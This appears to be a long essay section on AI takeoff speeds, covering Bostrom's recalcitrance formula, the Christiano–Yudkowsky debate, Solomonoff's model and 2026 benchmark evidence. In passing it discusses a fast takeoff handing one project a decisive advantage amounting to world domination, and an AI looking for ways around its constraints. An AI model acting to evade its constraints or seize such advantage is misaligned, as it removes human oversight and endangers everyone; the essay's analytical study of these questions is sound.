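Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's combined index of many benchmarks.

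This is a demanding test, and it reflects the particular tastes of one small organization. It also leaves out work that AI can already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The lack of any passes is therefore weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI does a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports that the best system's score rose rapidly, from 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began to 15.8 per cent by mid-2026, but AI still fell short on more than four-fifths of them.

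Mollick (2026), who studies entrepreneurship and AI, uses an easier standard than the one above in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asks only whether an AI equals most experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on computers. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost does, and he calls the result "Jagged AGI". He asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, in which he found no major errors, and he thought people would have needed months to make it. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The AI fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not noticed the problems itself.

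The gaps differ from one system to another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026), Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at software. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. None of these systems is an AGI in the sense of being able to do all the cognitive tasks that people can, and none is close to superintelligence.

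### Is "virtually all domains" a usable threshold?

That verdict was easy because the gaps are still large. It will get harder as they close, because Bostrom doesn't list the domains and there is no natural way to count them. Mathematics could be one domain or a hundred. AI is ahead of people in nearly every domain if each benchmark counts as one, but in almost none if each job does.

The word "greatly" is also a problem, because intelligence has no agreed scale and many tasks can only be done so well. Nobody can greatly exceed a competent adult at adding up a restaurant bill, for example, so any sensible reading has to exclude such tasks, and someone has to decide which ones.

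Some gaps also matter more than others. A machine that wrote bad poetry could still transform medicine, but one that could not tell an important result from a trivial one would be worse at every science. Two systems with the same number of weak domains could therefore have very different abilities, and the phrase "virtually all" does not distinguish between them.

The threshold works for extreme cases. As Yudkowsky puts it, if something can build a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star that captures its energy), it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent. But the threshold is much less useful as a warning, because people could argue about whether a system had crossed it until long after the system had become powerful.

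Skill at building better AI is the ability most relevant to an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom thought that a system with enough of it could acquire other abilities by improving itself. Epoch's results are more informative about this skill than about the definition of superintelligence. Hong found that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Those weaknesses would slow an automated AI researcher much more than an inability to draw a tidy chart.

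## Bostrom on how fast a takeoff would be

Weaknesses like these affect how soon AI will match people at AI research. In a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how long a machine would then take to go from human level to radical superintelligence. The answer doesn't depend on when the machine arrives. Human-level AI could be a century away and still take only a week to become radically superintelligent.

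Bostrom called this transition the takeoff. In his account it starts when a machine roughly matches a representative adult in a developed country, with the information and technology available to such a person in 2014. It ends with what he called strong superintelligence, far above the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. A machine could greatly outperform the best human minds and still fall short of that level.

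Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to negotiate treaties and replace policies that fail. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could respond, but mostly with the institutions they already had. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. Only preparations made beforehand would help, and one project might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. Bostrom admitted that history has no precedent for a moderate or fast takeoff, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades or more, but he still thought a slow takeoff improbable.

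### The formula and the crossover

Bostrom's reasoning starts from a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by skill. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. Intelligence can therefore rise quickly because people or machines are working very hard to improve it, because improvements are easy to find, or both.

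Some of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, some from the project's own team, and some from the rest of the world, such as a chipmaker that releases a faster chip. At first people do almost all of the work. If the system becomes capable enough, it eventually contributes more than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom called the crossover. After that, each gain in intelligence adds substantially to the effort behind the next one.

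Most projects are far from a crossover. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, illustrated this with Google in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so Google's next improvement comes about 1.0005 times faster. An AI doing AI research would feed back much more strongly, but to reach the crossover it would still have to outdo everyone else working on the problem.

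### Three kinds of recalcitrance

What happens after the crossover depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose that people supply a constant effort of 1. The system spends all its intelligence, I, on improving itself, so its effort equals I. It starts at I = 1, where its effort equals everyone else's, so the example begins exactly at the crossover. With t in years and recalcitrance R, the formula becomes

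dI/dt = (1 + I) / R

Let R start at 10, so that I initially rises at 0.2 a year. After that, R may rise in proportion to I, stay constant, or fall in inverse proportion to I.

| Recalcitrance | I after 2 years | After 4 | After 6 | After 6.9 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as 10·I | 1.37 | 1.70 | 2.01 | 2.15 | 3.90 |
| Constant at 10 | 1.44 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 3 | 13.8 |
| Falls as 10/I | 1.57 | 2.94 | 10.2 | infinite | – |

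With constant recalcitrance, the total effort 1 + I grows exponentially. It doubles from 2 to 4 in 10·ln 2, or 6.9, years, when I reaches 3. If the system had contributed nothing, I would have reached only 1.69. With rising recalcitrance, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and I settles into a steady gain of about 0.1 a year. With falling recalcitrance, I becomes infinite in the equation at 6.9 years, whereas people working alone would only have doubled it by then.

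Bostrom's own illustration assumes falling recalcitrance and a shorter timescale. He supposed that constant outside effort had been doubling a system's capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times more capable just under 18 months after the crossover.

The shape of the curve does not determine how long a takeoff lasts, because the starting recalcitrance of 10 was arbitrary. I takes 62 years to reach 1,000 if recalcitrance is constant and about 9,900 years if it rises. If recalcitrance were a thousand times lower throughout, those times would shrink to 23 days and ten years. Bostrom could therefore hold that a fast or moderate takeoff was possible even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose slightly, because machines working at electronic speed might start out improving very quickly.

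### Why Bostrom expected low recalcitrance

Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might well drop around the human level, partly because a single missing insight might hold AI back until everything else was in place. Once somebody found it, the system might jump from below the human level to far above it. He also imagined a system with two parts, a set of specialized techniques and a general reasoner. The reasoner could improve for a long time without anyone noticing, because the specialized techniques still gave better answers. Once the reasoner overtook them, the whole system would suddenly start improving at the reasoner's pace.

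AI has not advanced much in that way so far. Developers have got better results by adding compute, data and many algorithmic improvements, and their systems have passed people at different skills at different times. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, given how rarely any technology makes one, though it treats the question as open. Still, a late insight may be more plausible now than the steady record suggests. Today's systems can prove famous theorems but have trouble recognizing which of their findings matter. If one discovery fixed that weakness, they could make use of many abilities they already have.

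A missing insight would mainly explain a sudden arrival of AGI. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) calls this hypothesis "sudden emergence" and separates it from an "explosive aftermath". Either could be true without the other. For example, AGI could arrive gradually and then improve explosively.

Bostrom expected cheap gains from hardware because there might be a hardware overhang, meaning that when somebody creates human-level software, enough computing power already exists to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. If the software ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more hardware.

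AI companies have left little hardware unused in this way, because they found that more compute made their models better and have been buying chips as fast as they can. Bostrom allowed for this possibility, noting that a project already using expensive supercomputers could not expand cheaply. A smaller overhang remains because training a model takes much more compute than running it. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, and each copy then needs ten chips to run. When training ends, the same chips can run 10,000 copies. The copies would have to share those chips with customers and experiments, but going from no human-level AI researchers to thousands would still be a large jump in research effort.

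A system could also earn money and buy more chips. Ben Hoffman models a simple version of this in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. If hardware and software matter equally, the system improves fastest by spending half its effort on its own code and half on earning money for hardware. Its progress would then depend on the wider economy, including chipmakers, as well as on rewriting its own code.

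Bostrom's argument about readable content has held up worst. He imagined a system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read far faster. Within a few weeks it would read the whole Library of Congress and know far more than any person. Someone in Grace's reading group asked why a machine would reach that level without having already read most of the internet. Language models did read a large part of the internet during training, long before they could match people at most work. Reading was a real source of rapid gains, but developers used it up on the way to the human level.

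Bostrom took a further argument from Yudkowsky, about the scale on which people judge intelligence. We think of a village idiot and Einstein as opposite extremes, although their brains are almost identical compared with a mouse's. An AI might therefore seem stupid for decades and then cross the whole human range in a month or so. But the human range looks wide when the measure is a whole job. AI has been superhuman at chess for decades, yet at the end of 2026 it still did most freelance projects worse than a paid professional.

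### Would effort rise as well?

Bostrom based his case on rising effort as well as low recalcitrance. He expected a system that reached the human level to attract money and researchers, and to contribute more itself as it improved. Grace looked for evidence that money speeds up technology. In renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980, she saw surprisingly little connection between the funding and the measures of progress, though this was only one example and she hadn't looked into it closely.

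The investment in AI came before systems reached the human level. Rapid growth in staff and chips raises the outside effort in Bostrom's formula, but it also means that the system must contribute more to reach the crossover. In the worked example, outside effort stays at 1. If it doubled every year, the system would need to double its own contribution every year to keep its share.

### Can anyone measure recalcitrance in advance?

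Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, and he called the formula merely qualitative. A system's recalcitrance is the effort divided by the improvement it produced, so one can calculate it only after the improvement has happened. Grace calls the formula "true by definition". Any rate of progress can be explained afterward by low or high recalcitrance, so the formula cannot predict how fast progress will be.

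Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance relied on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Hoffman objects that chipmakers kept putting more resources into each generation of chips, so steady progress may have come from rising effort. According to figures Thorstad cites, the research needed to keep transistor counts doubling every two years rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The counts themselves rose about three-million-fold. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, each year's gain became about three million times larger for eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence instead rises by one step each time the number of transistors doubles, each year brought the same gain for eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance rose eighteen-fold. The same history can therefore support predicting either a singularity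 or a slowdown, depending on how intelligence is measured.

Like recalcitrance, electrical resistance is just a ratio, voltage divided by current. It is useful because a given wire has nearly the same resistance each time somebody measures it. Recalcitrance could be useful too, if it followed a regular pattern and if there were a natural scale for intelligence. The best candidate for a scale is the amount of research a system can do, because that feeds back into the next improvement. Economists have taken this approach by measuring how much more research each doubling of efficiency requires. Bostrom's formula defines the quantity to measure, but it gives no reason to expect any particular value.

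### Benthall's limits on prediction

Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to settle the matter for prediction, an ability that every intelligent system needs. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from the same point as the top row of the table, that growth is merely linear if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. He wrongly claims that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, though Bostrom discusses how the easiest improvements tend to be made first. He then argues that improvements in prediction must run into limits.

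He models a system that starts with some degree of belief in each of various hypotheses, its "prior", and updates those beliefs as data comes in. There are four ways it might predict better:

- It could do the calculation more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without using data.
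- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

An AI that rewrites its own code can improve only its accuracy and speed, and both have limits. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion through self-modification alone is very unlikely, and that regulators of hardware and data may matter more than the people who design algorithms.

A ceiling matters only if it is near, and the gains in training efficiency since GPT-2 suggest that the methods of 2019 were far below their ceiling. An AI doing AI research is also not stuck with its prior in the way Benthall's model suggests. Developers often change a neural network's design so that it learns more from the same examples, which amounts to giving it a better prior, and an AI could test such changes on data it already had.

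Benthall's argument about data is stronger, at least when the data has to come from outside the system, such as the effects of a new drug on patients. But in mathematics or programming, a system can set itself endless problems and check its own answers. Bostrom also never limited a takeoff to self-modification, because he counted new hardware and new content too. Benthall acknowledges that his argument isn't decisive.

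### A slightly worse machine comes first

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, accepted that AI would transform the world very quickly but doubted that it would do so without warning. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. That earlier AI would already make growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The same reasoning applies to the AI before it, so progress should speed up continuously, across many companies, until the most powerful systems appear in a world that AI has already changed.

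Applied to Bostrom's model, this means that AI would reach the crossover gradually. An AI that does 60 per cent of the work would follow one that did 50 per cent, which followed one that did 40. But continuity alone does not limit speed, since every row of the table is a smooth curve, including the one that becomes infinite. Christiano's argument is about how much warning people would get and what the world would look like when the steep part began.

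Yudkowsky replied that a nearly finished technology often has almost no effect. An hour before scientists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in 1942, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost good enough, but it was not 95 per cent as useful as the finished pile. Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain, but they have made no progress towards spaceflight. He expected AI to cross a similar threshold of generality, and he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker systems from changing the economy much before then.

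Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, so their failure at it shows little about what happens when designers pursue usefulness at every step. AI companies do pursue it, and they sell each model along the way.

Progress up to late 2026 has looked more like Christiano's picture. Imperfect systems have been useful for years, and they help write the code for their successors while still failing at much ordinary office work. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay on the newsletter site Interconnects, describes AI tools abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs, but concludes that self-improvement, though real, does not lead to a fast takeoff. This does not rule out a later threshold, because Yudkowsky's view also allows weaker systems to have modest effects before it.

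### How fast "slow" is

Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", but he used the term very differently from Bostrom. He meant that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, and Christiano's definition allows a one-year doubling soon afterwards. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this kind of trend "continuous, but fast". In Bostrom's terms, it would probably be a moderate takeoff.

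Whether a takeoff passes this test depends on how quickly AI's share of output grows. Suppose that AI does the same work as people, so that their outputs add up, and that human output stays at 1. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, so the total nearly doubled. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so this takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output grew by just 12.5 per cent over the previous four years, so this takeoff counts as fast.

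Christiano gave the tripling example in the discussion around *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. He wrote that when he proposed this test, he put the chance of a fast takeoff by its standard at 30 per cent, and that he had since raised his estimate to 40 to 50 per cent.

A gradual takeoff might still leave little time. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

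## Yudkowsky on what reinvested intelligence returns

The steepness of a takeoff depends largely on how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky's 2013 report is about this gain, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could use its intelligence to get more hardware, run faster or write better algorithms. Each of these would give it more thinking to apply to the next improvement, and he wanted to know whether the process would die out or explode.

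### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky started with a simpler process, the nuclear chain reaction that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team set off in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

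Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass this threshold between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks. While the team added the 57th layer, rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, suppressed the reaction. The team then pulled one rod out six inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and flattened out. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

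At that point k was 1.0006. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the neutron level rose slowly only because the reaction depended on them. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, which come out at once, k was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi could control the pile because he understood how its atoms behaved. Someone who had only watched the neutron level, or had kept adding bricks to see what happened, could have caused a disaster.

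Yudkowsky used the pile as an illustration and did not claim that minds behave like uranium. Uranium doesn't push the rod back out, while an AI could look for ways around its constraints. In his account, chip factories correspond to the late neutrons, because an AI that had to wait for new chips would improve slowly even if each generation of chips helped a lot. It would improve faster through small gains that came quickly. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the investor keeps reinvesting, far more than one that returns 100-fold once a year.

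In this comparison, a constant k above 1 gives only exponential growth, however fast. For the growth rate to rise, k has to increase or each round has to get shorter. Yudkowsky's "explosion" can therefore mean either very fast exponential growth or growth whose rate keeps rising.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

He described three positions in the debate by the value of k that each implies. The "intelligence fizzle" has k below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in performance, so an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself might gain only log(w). Reinvesting that gain gives log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the gain rises from 6.908 to 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one, such AIs would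 not be worth building, and Moore's law would end because nobody needed faster chips.

The rush to buy AI chips shows that the commercial part of that story was wrong, but the assumption about returns has held up better. A company may need several times more compute for each noticeable improvement and still find every one worth paying for.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, replacing some of them with machines would not change the pattern, and no single AI would contribute much compared with billions of people. Growth would rise gradually as AI took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and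 a year.

In Yudkowsky's "intelligence explosion", prompt k is well above 1. People invented farming, science and computers, but none of these let them enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be far faster than ours. He also repeated his 2008 prediction that a system improving itself without outside help would "flatline or foom". The steady progress of recent years doesn't test this prediction, because today's systems get an enormous amount of outside help.

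### Causes beneath the curves

Yudkowsky listed a good deal of evidence for choosing among these cases, but the records support different answers. Intel spent exponentially more on research, but its chips improved faster than its spending rose. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Anyone can pick the record that resembles the future they already expect. He argued that all the records are true, so they must describe different parts of the same process, and that researchers should look for causes that would produce all of them.

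In 2001, Yudkowsky questioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph on which Moore's law continued past the point where a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, and on to a billion times that. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should stay the same once much more powerful minds were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep the trend going. He took the trend as fundamental and assumed that engineers would supply whatever was needed to sustain it. Yudkowsky thought the engineers' work caused the trend, so faster engineers should speed up Moore's law.

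He compared Kurzweil's mistake to one that the economist Robert Lucas identified in 1976. While the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the Fed let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation and changed their behaviour, and the old relationship shifted. The Lucas critique is that a pattern may fail when the conditions behind it change, so a forecaster needs to model the behaviour that produces it.

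Hanson defended the opposite habit, which psychologists call taking the outside view. People who plan their Christmas shopping in detail tend to finish later than they predict, and they would predict better by asking when they finished last year. Hanson applied this to growth. He counted perhaps four past transitions to a faster pace (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred that another might be due within a century and would bring doubling times of a week to a month. In a later version, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected a transition some time in the next few centuries that would last about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster.

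Yudkowsky objected that people who take the outside view cannot agree on what to compare AI with. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone online chose prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky also thought the outside view works best when the new case resembles the old ones, as one Christmas resembles the next.

Causal models have the same weakness, because people also disagree about causes, and Yudkowsky admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to scarce data. Hanson worried that anyone can invent hidden quantities, such as the "difficulty" of improving chips, and thought such ideas should first prove useful on familiar problems. Economists have since partly answered this worry by estimating how much more research each step of Moore's law required, which gives a measure of that difficulty.

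### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

Yudkowsky's simplest example of a curve feeding back on itself works like the one at the start of this subject, in which AIs run on the computers they are making faster. He assumed the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, as in Moore's law. The next then takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the whole series adds up to 36 months. If the AIs speed up continuously instead of only at each doubling, their speed S obeys dS/dt = 0.0385·S², with t in months. This is the equation from the start of this subject with a = 2, and S reaches infinity after 26 months.

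Kurzweil had suggested that the work might get harder as fast as the researchers got better. The table shows how long each doubling takes if each one requires a fixed percentage more work than the one before.

| Extra work for each doubling | First four doublings, in months | Speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | After 36 months |
| 14 per cent | 18, 10.3, 5.9, 3.4 | After 42 months |
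| 50 per cent | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | After 72 months |
| 100 per cent | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Never |
| 200 per cent | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | Never |

Kurzweil's answer corresponds to the row for 100 per cent. The historical figure is only about 14 per cent for each doubling, based on the eighteen-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites. So the history of chips supports Yudkowsky on this point, as long as the difficulty doesn't suddenly jump and researchers speed up in step with the chips.

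The second condition already looks doubtful. Around 2004, single processors largely stopped getting faster at carrying out one step after another, and later chips mostly do more things at once. The example also ignores the time it takes to build factories. Yudkowsky did not rely on the example himself. He had first asked the question at seventeen, and by 2013 he expected an AI to improve its algorithms or take over existing hardware long before it waited for new chips.

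Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had built a fuller version that includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

Spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The price of computing falls faster as the community grows. The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years if c stays at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The community becomes infinite after about four and a half years if R is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21 and a half years if it is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than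 five times as long, because falling prices make up for most of the lost money.

Solomonoff warned that infinities like these usually mean the equations are breaking down. He claimed only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Even this fuller version leaves out the growing difficulty of research.

### Brains and natural selection

Most of the evidence Yudkowsky discussed concerns the evolution of human intelligence. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. He did not think size explains most of the difference in intelligence, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if a larger brain had been enough.

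Yudkowsky asked why the brain grew at all, since it uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have kept the energy saving and the brain would have shrunk. Brains grew instead, which suggests that better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox: when lighting becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more overall. Yudkowsky concluded that large gains in intelligence had not needed exponentially more hardware. He also thought that an AI design might pass k = 1 just by running on far more chips, since extra hardware makes every improvement to the algorithms more useful.

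*The Curve of Capability* draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Worms have hundreds of neurons, insects have thousands, and vertebrates have millions or billions, so each major gain in ability seems to require multiplying brain size. The two arguments cover different periods of evolution, and both could be right. Yudkowsky also admitted that the fourfold growth provides almost no basis for estimating returns numerically. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so the benefits of further growth may have levelled off.

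By Yudkowsky's figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, he would expect the later step to have taken far longer.

Yudkowsky thought it quite likely that natural selection concentrated on brains more and more, so that the shorter period contains much more selection, but he argued that this can't hide a collapse in returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of roughly 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 768 generations, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes nearly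 7,700. If better brains had brought ever smaller advantages, their evolution would have almost stopped.

The weakness of this calculation is that it measures fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants. Christiano's objection to the comparison with chimpanzees, which *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes, applies here too. A slightly cleverer person might win mates and status from slightly duller rivals, and so have many more children, without being much better at solving problems. Yudkowsky acknowledged that sexual selection could inflate the returns in this way. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's response, but it reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments are so speculative.

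Yudkowsky argued that natural selection pushed on brains from outside at a fairly steady rate, while a self-improving AI would push harder on its own design as it became more intelligent. If steady pressure produced steady gains, growing pressure should produce accelerating gains. Evolution also built humans without foresight, so he thought an AI might start an explosion while still worse than people at computer science, as long as it could try enough designs. His best guess for the starting point was somewhere between an improved version of existing automatic programming tools and many fast copies of John von Neumann.

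### Gains that happen only once

Our ancestors may have made some gains that nobody can repeat. Humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but no single human could have done it. It took knowledge that language and writing had let millions of people accumulate over many generations, and a species can gain that ability only once. Becoming general enough to understand ideas such as algebra at all may be another one-time gain. If these two gains explain most of our success, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to what a better brain would achieve.

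Yudkowsky accepted that such thresholds exist, but doubted that a species as young as ours had already crossed all of them. People still can't copy a skill from one person to another, rewrite their own mental machinery or carry out a billion steps without an error. He thought we might be 10 per cent or even 0.03 per cent of the way to some thresholds, rather than 99 per cent.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives the best rival explanation. It attributes the sudden rise of humans to culture, which removed a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. Evolution had almost no way to pass on what individuals learned, and progress became vastly faster once culture could. AI developers never had this bottleneck, since each new model learns from what people have already written down, so there is no reason to expect the same jump. I find nothing in the fossil record that could decide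 between this explanation and Yudkowsky's. However, some of the advantages he listed already exist. Companies can copy a trained AI system as often as their chips allow, which has made AI very useful but has not yet set off an intelligence explosion.

### Chess, speed and numbers

Yudkowsky had cleaner data from chess. Steady gains in rating required exponential growth in hardware, as in the survey that Thorstad cites, but better programs raised ratings more than better hardware did. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, which would make it about an 18 to 1 favorite over Deep Blue.

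The comparison is somewhat unfair to Deep Blue, which also used hundreds of special chess chips that the arithmetic figure leaves out. It still shows that algorithms can have a lot of room for improvement. It is much weaker evidence about reinvestment, because Rybka's greater skill at chess gave it no ability to write chess programs. Human programmers made the improvements, and sharing their code sped up the work.

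He also considered what an AI would gain from thinking faster. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so ten people working for a year can't always do what one person can do in ten years. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their progress depends more on the researchers' thinking than on their instruments. Particle accelerators and large telescopes run around the clock, so faster physicists and astronomers would mostly spend more of their time waiting for data.

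By Yudkowsky's test, AI research looks more like astronomy than like an ordinary laboratory, because AI companies keep their chips busy day and night with experiments and training runs. That makes faster thinking alone less valuable in the field where an intelligence explosion would have to start.

More researchers might help even less than faster ones. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game on the internet against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. The team played much better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this to show how badly human minds combine, since they can share thoughts only by talking. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and Yudkowsky said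 this substantially weakened the evidence.

Science seems to scale badly too. If that is because problems keep getting harder, or because discoveries have to come one after another, a large population of AIs would face the same limit. Yudkowsky mostly blamed problems with human institutions, such as bureaucracy and the small number of people whose ideas get attention. The measurements of falling research productivity that Thorstad cites fit the idea that problems are getting harder at least as well. They cover chips, drugs and crops. Different kinds of organizations study these, and it would be odd if all of them became badly run at the same time.

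Solomonoff expected machines to combine better than people for another reason. In an afterthought to his essay, he wrote that two experts in the same head are better than two in the same room. The parts of one large machine could exchange everything they knew, so he thought multiplying its capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n.

### How efficient civilization is

Yudkowsky argued that although an AI has to compete with the thinking of all humanity, only a tiny part of humanity's computing power goes into any scientific problem. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons that have a thousand connections apiece and fire 100 times a second, perform nearly 10²⁶ operations a second in total. But most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend years at school and repeat one another's work. Even at their best, they use brains that evolved for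 other purposes, which is why a pocket calculator beats them at multiplication. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilization effectively applies to the problems that matter.

The direction of the argument is right, but he had no way to calculate the size of the discount. He also assumed that the AI would have good algorithms. AI companies now have far more than moderate funding, and their systems still can't do all the work of their own researchers. Either the discount is smaller than he thought or the algorithms are still much less efficient than the brain's, and we can't tell which from the total.

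Hanson often asks, reasonably, why AIs wouldn't have to support themselves as people do, who spend most of their time on food, housing and other ordinary work. Yudkowsky replied that one AI far ahead of its competitors could earn money easily and spend most of its computing power on research. His reply assumes there would be a single leader, which is a separate dispute.

### Turning the positions into models

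Since each piece of evidence had more than one reading, Yudkowsky proposed that both sides write their views down as mathematics. He suggested three steps:

1. Take one person's position and express it as curves that relate investment to results. State which curves the historical record is supposed to rule out, and why.
2. Put several positions into a common model, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
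3. Build a model broad enough to include something like the truth. Give simple, regular curves more weight, update the weights on the historical evidence, and see how far the predictions change when the assumptions do.

He expected the third step to answer a few crude questions, such as whether an explosion would happen, but not to predict its date or exact speed. He said he expected an explosion, and he thought history had already ruled out most regular curves that would not lead to one.

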